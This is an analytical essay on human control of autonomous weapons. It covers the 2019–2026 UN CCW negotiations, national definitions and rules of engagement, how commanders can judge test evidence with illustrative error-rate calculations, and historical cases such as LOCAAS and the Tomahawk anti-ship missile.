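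The Dutch government puts even more weight on the decision to launch. After two advisory councils reported in 2015, it defined an autonomous weapon as one that people decide to deploy, that attacks targets matching criteria people have set, and that nobody can stop once the attack has begun. It placed human control in what the councils called the "wider loop", which covers choosing the targets and the weapon, planning the time and place of the attack, and estimating the harm to civilians. On this account, a commander who decides against launching is exercising that control.

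If an operator can recall the radar hunter by radio, it falls outside the Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon, but the United States still classifies it as one and requires senior review. Two allies in a coalition might therefore apply different procedures to the same weapon.

### From a general approval to one mission

Once a weapon is in service, rules of engagement can narrow its use. The US standing rules are permissive, so a commander may generally use any lawful weapon available unless a higher authority has restricted it or reserved the decision. A theatre commander worried about the radar hunter might require units to ask permission before each launch, or forbid launches within ten kilometres of a town. Subordinate officers can tighten such rules but not loosen them. If they restrict something the secretary of defense has authorised, they must report it up the chain, which could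 make some of them hesitate.

A senior commander may withhold the weapon even if nobody has found it unlawful. The reason might be that an allied ship nearby uses similar radar, that a strike across the border could widen the war, or that the force has only six of the weapons left.

Lawyers take part in these decisions but do not usually make them. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to have legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level. In the valley, an adviser might notice that the radar hunter was approved based on tests over open sea, and recommend that the commander wait for a survey of the civilian signals. The commander can reject that advice, but would then find it much harder to claim ignorance if the weapon hit a weather station.

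In coalition operations, some governments appoint an officer, often called a "red card holder", who can refuse to let their country's forces or equipment take part in a particular strike. This is among the clearest powers of refusal in military practice. But it protects only that country's own policy, and an ally with a different policy may still carry out the strike.

### The first years in Geneva

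The UN talks have produced no comparable procedure. In 2019, the states in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed eleven guiding principles. They affirmed that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Under the principles, "human-machine interaction" should ensure compliance with the law, but it could take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, a newsletter from the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, pointed out that the group's report that year did not refer to human control.

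In 2023, the group concluded that states must not use such weapons if they are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law". Article 36, a British campaign organisation named after the treaty provision, called this circular in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023). The criticism seems right, because the conclusion doesn't help a reviewer decide which weapons are incapable.

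Later that year, states asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the work and kept revising a single "rolling text". A November 2024 version would have prohibited states from using systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. This would have given commanders a ground for refusal separate from the ordinary rules on attacks.

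In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether the phrase allowed people to exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects and engages its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If it did, a careful launch decision could satisfy the requirement by itself.

### The draft of December 2025

By December 2025 the separate prohibition was gone. The CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) had instead provisionally agreed that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. This wording made control a means of complying with the law, so a state that believed it could comply with very little control could argue that little was needed.

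According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair also moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move is consistent with the view that the phrase adds to existing law, though several governments deny that it does.

Two prohibitions in the draft correspond to the decisions to reject and to withhold. The first would bar states from using a weapon in any circumstances if it was inherently indiscriminate, caused unnecessary suffering, or was otherwise incapable of lawful use. The second would bar them from using a weapon in particular circumstances where nobody could foresee and contain its effects as far as IHL requires, so it could forbid the radar hunter over the town and permit it over the sea.

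The draft then listed five ways in which states "should" ensure human judgement and control:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
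- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

A commander settles most of these before launch. The "and/or" weakens the fourth, because it lets a state field a weapon with a self-destruct timer and no communication link. Even if the operator saw refugees entering the valley, that weapon would keep searching for targets until the timer ran out. The fifth could be taken to exclude soldiers as targets, since lawyers normally use "objects" for things and not people. Campaigners evidently did not rely on that reading, because nine months later they were still asking for an explicit ban on systems that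 target people.

Before deployment, states were to conduct legal reviews, test the weapon in realistic simulations, train its operators, and take measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They were also to review later modifications with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to remove the word "significant". The objection has some force for the radar-hunting weapon, because adding one signal to its stored list may seem minor to an engineer but could put a whole class of civilian equipment at risk.

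On 1 December, the UN General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), its third resolution on the subject in three years. The non-binding resolution asked states to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" and affirmed that human rights law, as well as IHL, applies to these weapons. It stressed the importance of the human role in the use of force but did not mention human control.

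### What states removed in September 2026

The group held the last session of its three-year mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft final report circulated on 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September, and the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). The July draft went further than the December one in requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC (2026) argued in a working paper that this requirement helped implement the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

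Human Rights Watch's speech *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the measures on human control and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". But the wording changed to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

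Two days later, the chair explained why he had deleted a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He said that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations, while "should" might weaken existing obligations, according to a transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). South Korea, France and Canada were ready to accept the revised text. Switzerland called the text the minimum and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package.

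The deletions came the next day. As delegates met, Reuters reported that American and Russian opposition had made agreement uncertain (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The Washington Post later reconstructed the day from documents and three people familiar with the discussions. According to IANS's summary of that account, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text in private, after the UN had switched off its cameras and civil society observers had been asked to leave. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. Neither government responded to the newspaper's questions.

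The group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The official adoption date is 4 September, and that evening the chair had proposed to "stop the clock".

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Making and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States refrain from it | Removed on 3 September |
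| Human review of targets identified by AI | Required before an attack, according to the Washington Post | Removed on the last day |
| Predictability and reliability | Required | Removed on the last day |
| Traceability and explainability | Required | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | States give them due regard | Removed on the last day |
| Design and development | States take the rules into account | References removed |
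| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |

The loss of the requirement for human review is the most striking, but the requirement's meaning is unclear. The December draft did not state such a rule explicitly. Its nearest provision called for a human to assess the legal obligations, especially the effects of the targeting functions. If the later clause required a person to check each target before the strike, it would have excluded every weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention, the type the report was about. It may have required something looser, such as checking the list of target types before launch.

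The removal of "predictability" and "reliability" is easier to interpret. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in that paragraph as agreed IHL terms with a shared meaning, and he had added definitions to persuade them. Their objection has a legal basis, since Additional Protocol I does not use these words. But a commander who does not know how reliably a weapon recognises its targets will struggle to apply the protocol's rules.

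A smaller change, which received less attention, concerns how well a weapon must be understood. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood". The September text requires only that its use and anticipated effects *can* be understood, because the chair considered understanding difficult to guarantee. The radar hunter could therefore meet the September wording if an engineer at the factory understands it, even if the officer launching it does not.

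Both sides could claim something from what remained in the report. It still requires control and human judgment for compliance with the law, and still restricts weapons that cannot comply. It describes an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with fatal results, without intervention by the person operating it. According to the United Nations transcript of the last afternoon, the chair stated for the record that this depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone with an optional autonomous mode would therefore seem to qualify even if its commander always leaves that mode off. The chair also interpreted "specific group of targets" much as the American directive does, so a weapon sent after any radar of a given model still counts as autonomous.

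In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari calls the description a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final one covers any that are "operating together" with it. The chair believed that the two wordings meant the same thing. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and a third system may strike it, and these roles can change from hour to hour. Sari points out that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon, and that legal review could extend to sensors that merely might feed into an attack.

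Before the report's adoption, Turkey declared that the references to control and human judgment create no new standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It read sentences containing "must" as reflecting only the obligations each state already has, and said it would conduct legal reviews on that basis, as a state outside Additional Protocol I. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. Turkey spoke only for itself, but other states will find it hard to argue that the report settled these questions, because Turkey joined the consensus after saying that the report did not settle them.

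### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting in September, shows that governments were already far apart when they discussed the report there. Austria regretted the last-minute deletions but wanted to turn the remaining text into a protocol because it feared a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It called human control an important element in complying with IHL but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

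Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporting states. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, which made them a majority of its members, but a majority was not enough under the consensus rule.

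Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal weakened during the week. It began as a plan, backed by a clear majority, to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main terms were all in square brackets, which usually means that states have not agreed on them. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. A version from about two o'clock on Saturday morning still included a plan to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to that wording too, and it was gone by half past three. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of this account come from corridor conversations about closed meetings, but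 the outcome matches other reports.

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft the text, according to the legal news service Jurist. States will decide only after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward. Foulkes (2026) reported in *Killer robots*, for the US broadcaster NPR, that humanitarian groups see military AI advancing far faster than the diplomacy.

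Treaty supporters argue that governments did not write the existing laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind. They also want common rules soon because armed forces are already using autonomous weapons. The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argues that IHL already governs these weapons, that regulation must consider defence interests, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

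The opponents are right that IHL already applies, which nobody in the talks seriously disputes, but that does not address Austria's worry. The American and Dutch governments disagree about whether a weapon that an operator can recall is autonomous, and the ICRC and its critics disagree about when an attack begins. A treaty could settle such points, but it might not if states wrote it by consensus, since the September report reached agreement partly by leaving out the terms on which they differed.

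### What this leaves to the commander

None of the UN texts specifies how long the commander in the valley may let the radar hunter fly, how large an area it may search or how many radars it may strike. The December draft named the right variables but set no numbers for them, and perhaps could not have, because an hour over empty sea is very different from an hour over a road full of refugees. The American directive also sets no numbers. It requires the weapon to stay within the limits the commander intends, and leaves the commander to choose limits that are lawful.

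The commander also has to judge how much understanding is enough. The September report would not entitle a commander to demand reliability figures from the manufacturer, because states removed the reference to reliability. The directive is more useful, since a US commander knows that the weapon should have passed realistic tests before fielding, unless someone waived them. In either case, the commander can still refuse because nobody knows what the weapon will hit. The rules on indiscriminate attacks provide that ground for refusal, and the negotiators in Geneva had no power to remove them.

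A commander has more discretion to refuse a launch than to approve one. The commander can withhold the radar hunter for reasons of law, policy or caution without making a special finding, although superiors may ask for an explanation. To launch it, the commander must stay within the limits set by the legal review, the tested uses, the rules of engagement and the law on attacks. An operator has less freedom to refuse. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, but neither the directive nor the UN drafts give an operator a right to refuse a launch that merely seems unwise.

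Two conscientious commanders could therefore read the same documents and reach different decisions. One might send the radar-hunting weapon over the whole valley for six hours, relying on the manufacturer's tests and a quiet road. The other might limit it to twenty minutes above an abandoned quarry, or decide not to use it. Both could describe their decisions as context-appropriate human judgement and control, and the texts agreed so far give little basis for saying that either has misread the phrase.

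## How a commander can judge whether the weapon fits the law and the mission

The commander who sends the radar hunter over the whole valley for six hours is trusting the manufacturer's tests. How reasonable that trust is depends on what the testers measured, how many trials they ran, and how closely the test range resembled the valley. Test results can help a commander estimate how often the weapon will hit a radar, how often it will hit something else, and how both figures change with a smaller area or a shorter flight, but they cannot establish what the law permits.

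### What the commander needs to know

| Information | What it covers in the valley | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Which signals or shapes trigger a strike, and what civilian equipment shares them | Manufacturer, technical intelligence staff |
| Sensor limits | How distance, darkness, rain and dust affect recognition | Manufacturer, testers |
| Tested conditions | The terrain, weather, traffic and radar models in the trials, and the number of trials | Independent testers |
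| Known failures | What the weapon has wrongly struck or missed, and when | Testers, units that have used it |
| Jamming and decoys | What the weapon does when the enemy blocks its signals or offers false targets | Testers, electronic warfare specialists |
| Software changes | Whether tonight's version is the one in the test report | Manufacturer, the office that manages the weapon |
| Means of stopping it | The range and delay of the radio link, and what happens if the link fails | Testers, operators |

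Besides this information about the weapon, the commander needs the intelligence staff to estimate how many radars are in the valley, how many civilian vehicles use the road at that hour, and how those vehicles register on the weapon's sensors.

According to the ICRC, a weapon's performance depends on several things that can go wrong separately: the target profile may fit civilian objects, the sensor may measure badly, the software may trigger a strike when it should not, or the munition may miss. The remedy depends on the fault. The commander can keep the weapon away from building sites if the profile also fits a type of crane lorry, but has to keep it away from houses if the munition sometimes lands thirty metres from its target.

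A failure rate is more credible if someone other than the developer measured it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing, which examines how well a weapon works in realistic missions. It requires a separate set of test data that developers never see, including examples unlike those in the training data. A developer who knew the test recordings could adjust the software until it passed, without making it better at recognising radars elsewhere. The manual does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because the department considers the test procedures for them immature.

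### From test results to a decision

With this information, the commander can work through five steps:

1. State the least that the mission must achieve.
2. List the limits that the force can place on the weapon and its surroundings.
3. Find the combinations of limits that would make the attack lawful.
4. Find the combinations that would achieve the mission.
5. If any combination does both, choose the one likely to harm civilians least. If none does, withhold the weapon.

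An order to "destroy the enemy's air defences" has no obvious stopping point, so the staff will tend to ask for the largest area and the longest flight. But if the aircraft can cross once three radars are out of action, the commander can leave the others alone, including any beside the refugees' road.

Boulanin and colleagues sort the available limits into three groups. Some apply to the weapon, such as limiting it to a single radar model, a forty-minute flight or four strikes. Others apply to the surroundings, such as closing the road or waiting for a time of day when nobody uses it. The rest concern people's ability to supervise the weapon and intervene. The commander should check that each limit works in practice. For example, an area limit is not much use if the enemy can jam satellite navigation and the weapon can then no longer determine its position.

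Checking the law before the mission makes it harder for a commander to convince themselves that a setting is lawful because nothing narrower would work. But the legal check also depends on the mission, because an attack too small to open the route may offer too little military advantage to be proportionate. The commander may therefore have to revisit the third step after the fourth.

A commander also needs to check the reasoning that links test results to behaviour on the battlefield. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices. Their focus was agentic AI, which pursues a goal through many steps with little direction, but their account of justified confidence also applies to the much simpler radar hunter. Justified confidence requires a claim about how the system will behave, evidence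 from tests, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. They found that the argument was the weak part for agentic systems. A system could satisfy every testing requirement without giving good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

They recommend making narrower claims. The claim that a weapon reliably distinguishes radars from civilian vehicles is very hard to support. It is easier to support the claim that the weapon, running a particular version of its software, will rarely strike anything but one model of radar truck on open ground in dry weather. A commander who restricts the weapon can therefore reduce the number of civilian vehicles it encounters and bring the mission closer to the test conditions.

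### A worked example

*The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real weapon.*

Suppose a version of the radar hunter also carries a camera to find radar trucks whose crews have switched the radars off. It examines every vehicle in its area once. It has a 90 per cent chance of detecting and hitting each radar truck, and a 0.5 per cent chance of mistaking each civilian truck for a radar truck and striking it. Each result is independent of the others, and there are enough munitions for every strike. The mission requires hits on at least three radar trucks.

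If *p* is the chance of striking any one civilian truck, the chance of sparing it is 1 − *p*. The chance of sparing all *n* trucks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one wrongful strike is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 200 trucks, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

| | Wide area | Narrow area | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radars | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Civilian trucks | 200 | 10 | 150 |
| Expected hits on radars | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
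| Chance of hitting at least three radars | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Expected strikes on civilian trucks | 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Chance of at least one such strike | 63% | 4.9% | 53% |

In the wide area, the weapon would treat about 99 per cent of the vehicles correctly, but about one in every five or six strikes would hit a civilian truck, because there are forty times as many trucks as radars. A commander told only that the weapon is "99 per cent accurate" cannot work this out. The staff need separate figures for missed radars and wrongful strikes, and an estimate of the traffic.

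Moving to the narrow area leaves out one radar and lowers the chance of success from 99 to 95 per cent, but it cuts the expected number of strikes on civilian trucks by 95 per cent. If the narrow area is feasible and would give the aircraft the same safe passage, the duty to take precautions strongly favours using it.

In the town the same four radars stand among 150 trucks, and tighter limits do not solve the problem. If the commander excludes one district, leaving three radars and 110 trucks, the chance of a wrongful strike is still 42 per cent, and the chance of hitting all three radars is only 73 per cent. If the commander instead allowed only three strikes, and the weapon came across the vehicles in random order, the chance of a wrongful strike would fall to about 38 per cent, but the mission would succeed only about 59 per cent of the time. The commander could wait for the radars or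 the trucks to move, or look for another weapon.

IHL sets no numerical threshold for any of these figures, so a commander cannot tell from a risk of 4.9 or 53 per cent alone whether an attack is lawful. The judgment also depends on how many civilians could be harmed, since a truck may contain one driver or a dozen refugees, and on the military advantage, since hitting three radars may save a surrounded unit or only shorten a supply flight. The ICRC and Wood would probably disagree about the town, as they do about other attacks in which civilian vehicles might trigger strikes. But if the commander concludes that the risk in the town is unlawful, and no narrower setting would reduce it enough and still achieve the mission, the commander should withhold the weapon.

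The calculation also assumes that the weapon examines each truck only once. If it circled and examined each of the ten trucks in the narrow area six times, with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of error each time, the risk of a wrongful strike would rise from 4.9 to 26 per cent. This is one reason to limit flight time even when the area is small.

Errors may not be independent either. The weapon might be wrong about 0.5 per cent of trucks because it always misidentifies one model in 200. If one company owns all ten trucks in the narrow area and they are the same model, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the weapon will strike all ten, and otherwise it will strike none. The expected number of wrongful strikes is still 0.05, but the weapon is far more likely to strike all ten than if its errors were independent. The commander should therefore ask which kinds of truck the weapon gets wrong,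 as well as how many.

### What a clean test record can show

The example treats the error rates as known, but testers have to estimate them from a limited number of trials.

Suppose testers drive 300 civilian trucks past the weapon and it would have struck none of them. A weapon that wrongly strikes 1 per cent of trucks would still pass all 300 trials about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the testers can therefore rule out error rates above about 1 per cent, but not lower ones.

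Statisticians call the general shortcut the rule of three. After *n* trials without an error, the highest error rate *p* compatible with the result is about 3/*n*, which comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*. Testers would need about 600 error-free trials to support the 0.5 per cent in the example, and about 3,000 to support a rate no higher than 0.1 per cent. If the weapon made one error, they would need about 4,700 trials to support the 0.1 per cent figure.

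A commander who has only the 300 clean trials should therefore calculate the risk for a true rate of 1 per cent. The chance of a wrongful strike would then be 9.6 per cent in the narrow area, 78 per cent in the town and 87 per cent in the wide area. These figures show how much worse the weapon could be while still being consistent with its test record, and are not predictions.

The 90 per cent detection rate needs the same scrutiny, especially since live firings are expensive and may have been few. Nine hits in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 61 per cent. At that rate, the chance of hitting at least three of the four radars in the narrow area falls from 95 per cent to about 49 per cent. The commander might then be accepting a risk to civilians for a mission with about an even chance of success.

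Tests must include enough trials and cover the right conditions. Testers would learn very little about how the weapon responds to other trucks in rain from three thousand passes by the same truck on a sunny airfield. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the weather, terrain, background traffic, friendly forces and enemy actions that an autonomous system might meet could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. Testers therefore have to choose a small sample, and they will overestimate the weapon if they choose mainly easy conditions.

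Computer simulation can cover far more combinations of conditions than live trials. But even a million error-free simulated passes support a conclusion about real trucks only if the testers have compared the simulation with live trials and found that it reproduces the weapon's mistakes, such as confusing a folded crane with a radar antenna.

The measurements must also match what the commander cares about. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. For example, a developer might report the proportion of photographs that the software labels correctly, when the commander needs to know how many civilian vehicles the weapon would strike in an hour.

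Testers can also find dangers before an error occurs by analysing how a system could fail. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a team that did this for an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, a type of software that learns patterns from examples. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues before it flew, including unclear procedures for passing control between human and software. The findings led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The case concerned flight safety rather than the choice of targets, but it shows how much a standard approval process can miss.

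### When the test results no longer apply

The rule of three assumes that the vehicles in the valley resemble a random sample of those in the tests. That assumption can fail in several ways, even after thousands of error-free trials.

An enemy who understands the weapon will look for its mistakes. Perhaps only one truck in 200 looked like a radar in the tests, but the enemy could collect such trucks in the valley and park them near the real radars, or fit cheap transmitters to civilian vehicles so that they match the target profile. An average error rate measured on ordinary traffic would then be almost useless. Decoys can also defeat the mission without harming anyone, because a weapon that uses its munitions on inflatable radars in an empty field leaves the commander with none to spare.

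Testers can prepare for this by having an opposing team try to deceive or jam the weapon. The Department of Defense recommends such adversarial testing but acknowledges that it depends on assumptions about the enemy that may be wrong. A good result shows only that the weapon resisted the tricks the team tried, so if intelligence suggests that the enemy has a new decoy, the commander cannot assume that the result covers it.

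New terrain can cause a weapon to misidentify targets even when nobody is trying to deceive it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and then misidentifies them in the desert. Such software may rely partly on the background, or on shadows and colours that change from place to place. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) points to evidence that AI models are often brittle near the limits of their capabilities, and that these limits are hard to predict. A weapon that works well on open ground might therefore fail among orchards without a gradual decline to warn the operator.

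The mission may change too. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb that engineers designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. People can adapt a weapon this way because they see how the new task differs and adjust. When a commander gives an autonomous weapon a new task, it may have to operate without that help, so someone needs to test it on that task first.

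Retraining the software can introduce new errors. If the manufacturer adds a new enemy radar to the target profile and retrains the camera software, the new version may recognise that radar perfectly but start confusing a bus with one of the older radars. Even 3,000 clean trials of the old version do not establish the new version's error rate. The Department of Defense's manual notes that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models, so a manufacturer's assurance that the data barely changed is not enough. Testers can replay old recordings through the new version to look for new mistakes, but they also need recordings that its developers have not seen.

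Some systems could keep learning after they enter service, although few do so yet. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be hard to notice until the vehicle avoids a dry field. Test results show only how such a system behaved when it was tested, and its software may behave differently in service.

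Richard and colleagues suggest handling the remaining uncertainty by deciding in advance when evidence expires and who is responsible for it. For the radar hunter, the test report might remain valid only for one software version, certain kinds of terrain and a list of known enemy decoys. A named officer would tell units when any of these changed, and the warning would have to reach the commander before the launch to be useful. Directive 3000.09 already requires the part of the US military that owns a weapon to monitor whether changes to the weapon's design or surroundings call for more testing.

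If the evidence is out of date, the commander can sometimes replace part of it. If the operation can wait, the staff could film the road with a drone for a day and run the film through the weapon's software without launching the weapon. If 300 different trucks passed and none matched the target profile, the rule of three would again give an upper limit of about 1 per cent, now for local traffic. The result would not cover a new decoy, a change in the weather or trucks that arrived the next day.

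### Whether a commander can understand enough

A commander may seem badly placed to judge software that even its engineers cannot fully explain, since many commanders will know far less about it than the engineers do. The exact patterns that such software uses depend on its training data as well as its code, so an engineer may be unable to find them by reading the code. In one Department of Defense example, a vehicle stops whenever it detects a certain shade of red because its software associates that colour with stop signs.

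According to Just Security, commanders need to know the risks of a particular weapon, but not how to code. Armies do not expect them to understand the physics of bullets and bombs in depth either, and specialists can supply the technical detail. The ICRC similarly says that a commander does not have to know how to build a bomb's guidance system, but does need to know whether the bomb follows a laser or satellite signals, because smoke can interfere with the laser and false signals can mislead a satellite receiver.

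US military lawyers Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compare an autonomous system to a platoon of Marines. A commander gives the platoon a mission and its purpose, then leaves the Marines some freedom in how to carry it out. The user of an autonomous system may likewise know its task without knowing exactly how it will perform it. This is a fair description of delegation, but Marines who find the road full of refugees can radio back and ask whether the order still stands. The radar hunter cannot do this, so the commander has to anticipate the refugees when setting its limits.

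How tight those limits are should depend on how well the commander understands the weapon. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that limited technical knowledge does not by itself rule out using an opaque system, but should influence how far people rely on it and what precautions they take. People who cannot gauge their own limitations may need to stay out of the decision. A commander using the radar hunter for the first time might begin with a short flight over an empty area, even if a more experienced colleague could justify a longer one.

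*Meaningful Human Command* (2023) envisages commanders learning how autonomous systems behave through exercises, trials and use in the field, which can give them knowledge that a written report does not. An exercise might show, for example, that the weapon's radio link fails behind a ridge, or that operators take twenty seconds to recognise a mistake. But a few successful exercises are a small sample. Ten flights without a wrongful strike would still be compatible with a wrongful strike on about one flight in four, so a commander's growing confidence should not replace the test record.

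A briefing on known failures can warn a commander only about problems that someone has already found. Before testers discovered the vehicle's problem with the colour red, such a briefing would have left it out. The briefing must therefore distinguish between conditions in which the weapon worked, those in which it failed and those in which nobody tried it. If it listed only known failures, an untested weapon would look better than one that had been tested thoroughly.

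The Department of Defense's guidebook describes task-based certification, which makes these distinctions easier to use. Testers approve an autonomous system for particular tasks and withhold approval for those in which it has not yet proved trustworthy enough. They can add tasks as the system improves, much as a trainee pilot gains qualifications one at a time. Testers might certify the radar hunter to attack radars on open ground but not in towns. Certification could also prevent the excessive caution the department warns about, in which commanders fail to use a system where it would work well.

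The commander could not base tonight's decision on a certificate alone, because it could not account for the traffic on the road or the enemy's latest decoy. But the commander can ask whether the testers tried the weapon near crane lorries and whether they used the version now on the launcher. If nobody knows, the commander can tell without reading any code that the 0.5 per cent figure may not apply.

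## Weapons that were withheld, restricted or used despite doubts

Officials and commanders have faced similar gaps in evidence with real weapons. Sometimes they kept an autonomous weapon out of service or paid for a version that let a person choose the target. The US Army at first told crews of the Patriot air-defence system not to use its automatic mode, later made that mode the default, and restricted it again after a Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft.

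Weapon failures are much more fully documented than decisions to reject weapons. After a missile hits a friendly aircraft, investigators question the crew and publish their findings, but the only public record of a decision not to buy a weapon may be a sentence in a trade magazine or a former official's recollection.

### Missiles that search an area

In the early 1980s, the US Navy fielded the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could attack ships beyond the horizon. Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the crew fired it along a bearing, with an estimate of the target's range. If the missile detected no ship at that range, it began a radar search of the area the target could have reached at full speed since launch.

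That area grows quickly, because a ship moving at speed *v* for time *t* can be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². At 30 knots, a ship can travel 3 nautical miles in six minutes, so the circle covers about 28 square nautical miles. In half an hour it can travel 15 nautical miles, and the circle covers about 700 square nautical miles. The larger circle is much more likely to also contain a ferry or a tanker.

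The crew therefore needed good information about distant ships, which a submarine could not collect alone. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, an American association of submarine supporters, the missile was apparently usable only at ranges under 50 miles without outside help.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) reports that the Navy never fired the missile in combat and retired it in the 1990s. Work mentions the retirement without giving a reason, so it may not have been a refusal. The Navy may have worried about hitting the wrong ship, or it may have had few enemy ships to sink at that distance.

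The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) is a clearer case and closely resembles the radar hunter. The US Air Force wanted a small weapon to find mobile missile launchers, whose crews fired and then drove away. LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles with a laser radar, and destroy any object that matched its library of targets. In a full test in March 2003, it searched for and destroyed a target without help, according to the reference page *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*.

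The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, despite its success in the test. FlightGlobal's *LOCAAS seeks to add man-in-loop* reported that the Air Force had questions about how accurately and reliably the weapon chose its targets, and that planners wanted a person to take part in critical decisions. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, added a two-way satellite link. Work explains that Pentagon leaders considered the risk of unintended strikes too high, especially over larger areas or on longer flights. A link could have reduced that risk, but it would have raised the price of a weapon whose main attraction was its low price, and the enemy could have attacked the signal.

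Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, is not a neutral source, because he uses LOCAAS to argue that the American military can be trusted to turn down risky weapons. But the trade press reported the same doubts while the programme was running. Less is known about Tacit Rainbow, an American loitering weapon for attacking radars. Scharre and Horowitz record that the United States never deployed it, but do not explain why.

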